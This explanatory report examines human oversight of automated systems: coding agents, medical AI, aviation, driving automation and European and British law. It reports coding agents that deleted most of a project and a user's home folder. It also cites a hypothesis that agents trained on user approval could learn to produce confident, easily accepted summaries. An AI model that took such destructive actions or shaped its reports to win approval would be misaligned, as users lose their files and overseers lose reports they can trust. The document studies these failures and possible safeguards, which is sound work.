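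Many developers rely on the version-control program Git to restore old files. But Git covers only selected files within a project, and 42% of the harm was outside the project. An agent can also delete Git's own history, because it is stored in an ordinary folder.

### One deletion and a file system that could have reversed it

In one of the 290 reports, a Cursor user switched off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files in a project. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

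The user's decision was understandable because the protection was blocking a legitimate task. But switching it off also removed a safeguard against other deletions. An exception for the duplicates alone, or one that expired when the cleanup ended, would have left the rest of the project protected.

Another deletion started with a file named "~". On the command line, this character also stands for the user's home folder, which usually contains all their personal files. The agent tried to delete the file without marking the character as part of a name, so it deleted the home folder instead. A tired user could easily approve such a command, since the dangerous version differs from the safe one by a single character.

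The researchers propose a file system called YoloFS that makes both kinds of mistake reversible. It works in three ways:

- **Staging.** When the agent changes, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened. At the end, the user reviews a list of the changes and accepts or discards them, which the agent cannot do.
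- **Snapshots.** YoloFS saves the state after each command, so the agent can see what a command did and return to an earlier state.
- **Permission by file.** Reading a secret is irreversible, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, whatever command it uses.

With staging, the Cursor user would have seen a long list of deleted files and could have discarded the deletions. The researchers also tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of its task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

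The three remaining cases show that a person may still be the last safeguard. The test shows that a user could reject those changes, but it doesn't show that a hurried user would notice them in a long list. YoloFS also covers only files, so discarding an agent's file changes won't unsend an email or restore rows the agent deleted from a remote database.

### Stopping an agent and letting it wait

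A stop button limits how much there is to undo, but only if the user knows when to press it and the agent stops. Getting agents to stop can be hard. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code users could once stop all their background agents by pressing Escape twice. From 18 February 2026, Escape stopped only the main task, and the background agents continued until the user pressed Ctrl+F. Five weeks later, Anthropic changed the shortcut to Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+K, because Ctrl+F already had another use in the command line.

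Someone who learned that Escape stops everything could press it in an emergency and wrongly believe that every task had stopped. Users may well want to interrupt one task without losing the others, but emergency controls are most useful when people can operate them from habit. A designer should therefore keep the old shortcut for stopping everything and assign a different one to interrupting a single task.

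The release notes also list faults in these controls that Anthropic fixed. In one mode, the usual key combination for interrupting a program did not work. Background agents could disappear from view after the software compressed a long conversation, so users could not easily stop them. In the extension for the code editor VS Code, the rewind function, which returns the user to an earlier checkpoint, could fail without an error message. These faulty controls were pseudo-options in Sterz and colleagues' sense, and inspecting the menu would not have revealed the faults.

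An agent that needs approval while its user is away can pause. This is safe, but if it pauses five minutes after the user goes home, it does no more work that night. Users can avoid this by giving it broad permissions before they leave, but that removes the protection of the approval step. Since March 2026, Claude Code has also been able to forward approval prompts to the user's phone. The user can answer sooner, but probably sees less of the code and may be busy with something else. A cautious design would let users refuse or postpone any action from their phones, but approve only reversible ones.

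Staging is a better compromise. The agent can keep making changes that the user can discard later, and pause only before doing something irreversible, such as sending a message or opening a secret.

The returning user then has to find out what happened. When people return after at least 75 minutes, Claude Code suggests clearing the old conversation to avoid processing it again. That makes sense after a finished task, but if the agent is waiting for a decision, the user first needs time to catch up, like Bainbridge's operators who came in early to learn the state of the plant.

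### Friction and the temptation to switch it off

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing AI agents' work makes people worse at reviewing it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." Users get more material than they can read, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The shortcuts usually work, so people keep using them and gradually lose the skills they would need to notice when one fails.

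Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents may adapt to this. If a company trains its models on user approval as a sign of good work, a confident summary that a tired user accepts counts as a success. Later models could then produce more summaries that are easy to accept, even if nobody intends it.

The first part of the argument fits the evidence on fatigue and on the growing volume of code. The second part is a hypothesis about training, and Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened to any coding agent. They propose to interrupt the process with deliberate friction:

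| Friction | What the user does | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | Records their own judgement before seeing the agent's | Adopting the agent's answer as a starting point |
| Delay and choice | Decides whether and when to see the AI's output | Relying on help that is always there |
| Reasoning probe | Answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind | Approving by reflex |
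| Action gating | Verifies a consequential step, perhaps choosing between alternatives | Clicking "yes" to a single suggestion |

They also want employers to enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and keep people from approving work they benefit from.

One objection is that users will switch the friction off. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that started without prompts and the Cursor user who disabled delete protection also support the objection. A toolmaker that insisted on friction could also lose customers to one that didn't.

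An employer can prevent some of this by locking the settings centrally. Claude Code supports such policies, including scripts that run before an action and can block it. In early 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that let users' own settings disable these scripts. But even a locked control can become a formality, since a developer who has to explain every approval may soon paste the same explanation each time.

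Friction is therefore most likely to last if it is rare, and reversible changes can wait for batch review. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks and rotation have the further advantage of not depending on a tired person choosing to be careful.

But these measures take working time, so staff have a reason to avoid them when their employer rewards output. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. The company in He and colleagues' study measured success by merged pull requests, so each quick approval brought it closer to its goal.

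## When people lose the skill to take over

A human fallback can stop working a few years after launch even if nobody changes the product. Bainbridge warned that unused skills fade and that later generations may never acquire them, and this can happen in any workplace that leaves routine work to a system. The employer may also retire the manual tools because hardly anyone uses them, while the safety documents still name the same job title as the fallback.

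Suppose everyone in a department can do a task by hand when an automated system arrives. Each year 15% of the staff leave, and their replacements never learn the task. Of those who stay and still have the skill, 10% lose it. After t years, the share who can take over is

(0.85 × 0.90)ᵗ

or about 26% after five years. Regular practice that preserved everyone's skill would raise this to 44%, and training every newcomer once, on arrival, would raise it to 73%. The rates are invented, but a department with high staff turnover clearly can't rely on refresher sessions alone.

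A person can also have the skill and still fail, because they don't know what is happening at the moment. Each kind of loss needs its own remedy:

| What the person lacks | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A skill they once had | A doctor used to AI markings overlooks growths without them | Regular practice without the AI |
| A skill they never learned | A junior developer has always let an agent find the bugs | Teaching, with time to make and correct mistakes |
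| Awareness of the current situation | A skilled pilot doesn't know where the aircraft is | A clear display and time to catch up |

### Doctors' colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The equipment then switched the tool on or off automatically, depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before the tool arrived with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

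| Period | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Comparing days with and without AI in the later period would make the tool appear to add about 3 points, although the doctors had found at least as much before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way.

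The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier, more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the decline, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

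Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's markings may search less carefully without them, despite still being able to search well.

A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm was:

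| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may be temporary, since the doctors there were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. This is only partly reassuring, because when a tool suddenly fails, the people who have to replace it are still used to having it, as the Polish doctors were.

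The Norwegian result is also compatible with some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. The tool had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

Longer use has not produced a clear decline either. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and others of more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single centre. Unaided detection did not fall, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI tool. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura accepts that studies of deskilling differ too much to allow definite conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling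 from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. In a reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors, Budzyń and two co-authors have since described that study as hypothesis-generating.

### Learning to program with AI

The Polish doctors had learned to work unaided long before AI arrived, but a new developer may not get that chance. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial, run through an Anthropic research programme, that gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All the developers were told to work as fast as possible, had up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

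In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), developers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The AI group finished the coding task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill reviewers of AI-written code need most. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, typically three instead of one, and had to fix them on their own.

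Results within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| How developers used the AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Started by asking questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Let it write everything from the start | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
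| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are tiny, and developers chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it couldn't measure what developers would remember months later. Anthropic expects coding agents to have a larger effect than this chat assistant because they leave the developer even less to do.

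A second experiment included a delayed test. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) analyses results from 55 computing students who solved three problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the problems (89% against 69%) but remembered less about them, both immediately (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot very little over the two days, so the ChatGPT group remembered less because they had learned less to begin with. A refresher would not solve that problem, because the students never learned the missing material.

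*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found less discouraging results when it combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. Students who had learned with AI did much better than other students if they could also use it in the test (g = 0.76, where g is a difference in standard deviations, like Cohen's d), and about as well if they couldn't (g = −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). So AI doesn't necessarily prevent learning, at least in a course designed to teach. Shen and Tamkin's developers had a task to finish quickly, which is closer to ordinary work.

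Some similar evidence comes from medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI performed better in their later independent colonoscopies. With so few doctors, individual talent could account for the difference.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

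Pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues studied how this had affected pilots' ability to fly by hand. Flight Safety Foundation reports that they tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

The researchers removed the automation in steps, according to Inside Science. First they turned off the autopilot, so pilots flew the aircraft themselves but followed the computer's instructions. Then they removed those instructions, and pilots had to work out their course from the instruments. Finally they switched everything off, and pilots had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

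*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots were still good at controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments, even if they said they rarely practised these skills. They had become worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that this task is "flat-out intellectual work" and that it was where the worrying problems appeared.

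The experiment tested pilots at one point in their careers, so it can't show how good each had once been. But the pattern agrees with older research. *I think, therefore I hit*, a paper on drone operators, summarises that research as showing that people usually keep motor skills for years but lose cognitive skills much faster without training.

If the same is true of driving, the owner of a Level 3 car may still steer smoothly after a year of automated commuting but take longer to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. A short check of steering and braking would miss this. But practice won't make up for a lack of current awareness, because even a skilled driver who has just looked up from a film doesn't know what is in the next lane.

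The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows why it matters whether a skill has degraded or was never learned. The automation handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash as an example of skills that automation had degraded. But the contributing cause it quotes from the accident report is "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling", which means the crew had never had the chance to learn the skill. Practising approaches and landings by hand might not have taught it to them.

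Airlines now treat manual flying as a skill to maintain deliberately. The airline association IATA recommends regular practice, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes repeated notices from the US aviation regulator to operators that pilots must keep up their manual skills.

### Manual practice as a design feature

Product design partly determines whether people can practise. A company that removes the manual mode saves the cost of maintaining it, but also ends the routine work that kept its staff in practice. Keeping the mode only for emergencies is little better, because people would then have to use an unfamiliar tool in an emergency. The company could instead send a small share of ordinary cases through the manual mode.

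Unaided work may not be enough, however. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that decline, regular days without AI did not prevent it. Practice would probably have to include feedback, so that doctors learn what they overlooked. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of performance with and without it. These periods can also test the fallback, and in simulation no patient misses out on the AI's help.

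Hiding intermediate steps removes a different kind of practice. An agent that corrects its own errors out of sight saves the developer time, but the developer no longer sees the kind of errors that Shen and Tamkin's participants seem to have learned from. A tool could show what failed and let the developer suggest the cause before revealing the fix. Some products already have modes meant to help users learn, such as Learning and Explanatory in Claude Code and Study Mode in ChatGPT. The trial did not test these modes, so its results support the general idea more than any particular product.

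People under pressure may not use an optional learning mode. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next, despite stricter warnings. An employer that wants unaided practice therefore has to schedule time for it and have the software switch off the assistant, as the equipment did in Poland.

In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker players may have asked more often, so the help did not necessarily cause all of the difference. Still, a designer could reasonably make a hint easier to get than a complete solution.

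An employer's ordinary records may not show the problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly show people using skills they already have, not whether anyone is developing new ones. A software company can measure how much code its junior staff deliver with an agent and still not know whether any of them could repair that code without the agent.

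### Skills that may safely lapse

Not every lost skill is worth saving. Van de Sande and colleagues use the term "skill reallocation" for when people practise part of a task less because a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths might inspect hidden parts of the bowel more thoroughly or make better decisions about treatment. They compare this shift to the use of calculators, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if institutions don't preserve the abilities people need when the automation is unavailable or misleading.

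Not every manual skill needs to be preserved. A passenger in a Level 4 car, for example, doesn't need to be able to drive. Workers may not need manual skills either if the automation is reliable, its failures are obvious, and the work can safely wait until someone repairs the automation. An employer that lets these skills lapse has to stop naming its staff as the fallback.

Colonoscopy meets these conditions only in part. If the AI tool breaks down, a clinic can postpone examinations that are not urgent. But if the tool is running and misses a growth, nothing on the screen reveals the failure, and only a doctor who is still searching can find the growth. The Polish figures also don't show that the tool made up for the skill doctors may have lost. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the tool, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If a hospital let its doctors lose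 the ability to find growths unaided, it could no longer describe them as an independent check on the AI.

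## What the law requires and who is blamed

A law on human oversight can require a person to be present, require that person to have certain powers, or require evidence that the oversight works. European and British rules require a person or powers in varying degrees, but none of them sets a minimum share of errors that the person has to catch:

| Rule | Must there be a person? | What powers must the person have? | Must anyone show that it works? | Applies |
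|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Covers the system's design, not staffing | To understand, override and stop the system | People must be able to oversee it "effectively", but there is no set measure | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | Competence, training, authority and support | No | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions about people, with exceptions | Enough influence to make the review more than a token | No | Since 2018 |
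| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No, but a company that does without one must offer safeguards | Authority, discretion and competence to change the decision | No | Since February 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit or law enforcement. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also have a stop button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state.

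Article 14 covers most of the six conditions for a rescue but does not mention time. A provider could supply a clear display and a working override for a reviewer who has ten seconds per case. A regulator could object that ten seconds is too short for effective oversight, but would have to base that argument on one general word, "effectively".

Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest goal, since many developers knowingly approve permission prompts without reading them. The strictest provision covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities.

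Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An employer that assigns oversight to an untrained assistant who is not allowed to overrule the software would break Article 26, even if the software met Article 14.

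Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

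Some systems will escape the requirements for longer. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that a provider can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as its design stays materially the same. A company with a nominal human fallback therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design largely unchanged.

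The bans on certain uses of AI, the rules for general-purpose models and most transparency duties already apply. Companies also used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but the July regulation weakened this duty, and they now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning.

The AI Act will also have little direct effect on the products in the earlier sections. Cars are mostly outside its direct scope, and EU lawmakers are to write corresponding requirements into the vehicle approval rules instead. An ordinary coding agent is usually not classed as high-risk under the Act.

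### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts when a company can rely solely on automated processing to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as refusing a loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

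Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities said in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, not token, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk just confirms every score. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further, ruling that a credit score from another company can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it.

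The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." But because the authority found these decisions fully automated, the case doesn't settle how careful a human review has to be.

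Article 22 also gives companies a reason to create a nominal human fallback. If a person signs each decision, the company can claim that the restriction doesn't apply. To disprove that claim, a regulator has to investigate whether that person actually reviewed the decisions.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (since September 2026 the Information Commission), examined the human role in automated recruitment. Most employers thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager made the final choice. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that in practice the evidence indicated otherwise. In its case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all of them, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even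 though a person clicked the button.

A hiring process can therefore have a real reviewer for successful candidates and a nominal one for the rest. An employer would miss this if it checked only whether its managers had read the applications of the people it hired.

Under the ICO's test, a person must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Helping to design the scoring beforehand does not count. The test is more specific than the word "meaningful", but it concerns what the reviewer can do and whether they consider the case, not how many wrong rejections they catch.

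Since 5 February 2026, UK law has allowed companies to fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the new regime as "a right of challenge with safeguards". The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

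This weakens protection for people who never challenge a decision. But it removes one motive for pretending that a person makes the decision, because an employer can now admit that software rejects candidates and offer the safeguards instead of paying somebody to click "approve". The employer would then need people who can handle challenges properly, or human review of those challenges would be nominal too.

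The ICO's detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a consultation draft from March, and the regulator still described its guidance as forthcoming in a mid-November report. A statutory code of practice is to follow. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which would give it more weight than ordinary guidance.

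### False assumptions about the overseer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examined why oversight so often disappoints. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes 12 common assumptions that are wrong or too optimistic. Several correspond to the six conditions:

| Assumption | The EDPS's example | What was missing |
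|---|---|---|
| The overseer has authority | An advisory group on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to alter its use | Authority |
| The overseer can override the system | Polish job-centre advisers could override a profiling tool, but had too much work, and some managers forbade it | Time, authority |
| The overseer knows what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence | Understanding |
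| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations with simple explanations led to worse treatment choices | Understanding |
| The overseer wants to prevent harm | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume | Willingness to use authority |

Another of these assumptions is that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating by itself. The EDPS also warns against using people to compensate for a defective product. An organisation that expects its staff to catch every error may test the product less, leaving staff with more errors than they can catch.

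Most of the examples are well-known failures, so they show how oversight fails but not how often. The EDPS also says it is not interpreting the law, so a company could fully comply with the AI Act and still make several of these mistakes.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

The policy researcher Ben Green argues that such rules can be worse than having no rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, require that staff keep their discretion, or require meaningful human input. All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, but Green found that the research mostly contradicts this. People follow bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart.

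If so, the policies don't protect anyone. Green also claims that they do harm, because an agency can defend an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The promise of oversight makes the algorithm acceptable, and the agency can blame the official when it goes wrong.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

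Others would strengthen the overseer's position instead. Sterz and colleagues treat human oversight as one of several ways to reduce risk, and the EDPS adopts their conditions for making it effective. The EDPS wants organisations to give reviewers enough time, protect them from reprisals for overriding the system, and audit samples of their decisions. The legal scholar Johann Laux would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased, for example by limiting their terms and having them decide in groups.

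There is evidence for both positions. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. More time or a better display would not change those priorities. But people approved far fewer forbidden requests when Hossain and colleagues gave them better permission prompts, so better design can improve at least some forms of oversight.

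The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen while nobody knows whether human oversight works. Green would keep the system out of use, whereas most current rules let an organisation use it after appointing and equipping an overseer. Green's rule is safer where a wrong decision could send someone to prison or stop their benefits. It is harder to defend where officials deciding alone are known to be inconsistent, because keeping out a flawed algorithm may leave a worse process in place.

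### The moral crumple zone and the death in Tempe

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The EDPS quotes Elish's point that this protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

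One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system told a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators who relied on the light made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them.

The best-known case on the road is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber's self-driving division hit her at night as she walked her bicycle across a wide road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs the last seconds:

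| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at about 70 km/h | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | First detects Herzberg, but classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changes its classification several times, and so fails to predict her path | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 1.2 s | Recognises the danger but suppresses its response for a second | As above |
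| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 s | | Turns the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The alert came about 2.5 seconds too late for a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so it could not have helped anyone. If the car had given the alert when it first detected Herzberg, an average driver would have taken over with about 57 metres left, roughly twice the distance needed to stop with hard braking. But alerts for every unidentified object would have produced many false alarms, which is why Uber had added the one-second delay.

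Several of Uber's other decisions left more to the operator or made it harder for her to do the job:

- Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its self-driving system was on. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the others.
- The software could not class someone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing.
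- In late 2017, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one, so nobody else in the car could notice that the operator was looking down.
- A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

The operator also had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road. The NTSB found that she had repeatedly looked away during the trip and that her personal phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

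Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea describes how blame was distributed better than it supports the operator's innocence. An attentive operator might well have prevented the death, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had given one person a job that Bainbridge had called impossible 35 years earlier, and had hardly checked whether she was doing it. Prosecuting only the operator gave other companies little reason to staff such cars differently. Uber did restore the second operator, start monitoring operators in real time and leave the Volvo's emergency braking on.

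### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention poorly and exaggerated what the system could do. McGee testified that he had trusted Autopilot too much.

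On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company owed about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. In early 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

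The jury blamed the driver most, as the NTSB had in Tempe, but it still held Tesla responsible for its share. It could do so partly because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, whereas Arizona's prosecutors had to decide separately whether each party had committed a crime. McGee was also a customer, not an employee paid to supervise the system, so Tesla's advertising and design could count as part of the reason he relied on it.

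One verdict does not establish that makers usually pay. In 2023, juries in two California trials had found for Tesla in cases involving Autopilot.

### How liability affects the incentive to keep a nominal fallback

Suppose a safer automatic stop would cost a carmaker €50 per car and prevent crashes that cause €120 of harm per car over its lifetime. A maker that had to pay for all the harm would install it and save €70 per car. If courts assigned two thirds of the blame to drivers, installing it would save the maker only €40 in damages, €10 less than it costs. Naming the driver as the fallback in the manual would then save the maker money, whether or not the driver could take over.

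Punitive damages can reverse this. In the Benavides case, Tesla's bill was almost 1.9 times the total compensation. But if only one case in five ended that way and the maker paid nothing in the others, it would pay for about 38% of the harm on average. That is about €45 per car, still less than the safer stop costs.

Level 3 should give makers a better incentive, because a maker that tells drivers they may watch a film can't easily blame them for not watching the road. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes its Drive Pilot system caused while driving. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and makes a company answerable instead. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages.

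The law shifts only part of the responsibility from the driver to the maker. In Germany, the driver of a Level 3 car must take over even without a request from the system when obvious circumstances demand it. A crash victim there can claim from the car's keeper and the keeper's insurer, who may then try to recover the money from the maker by proving a defect. If that is too expensive or difficult, the maker pays nothing, even if the driver did nothing wrong.

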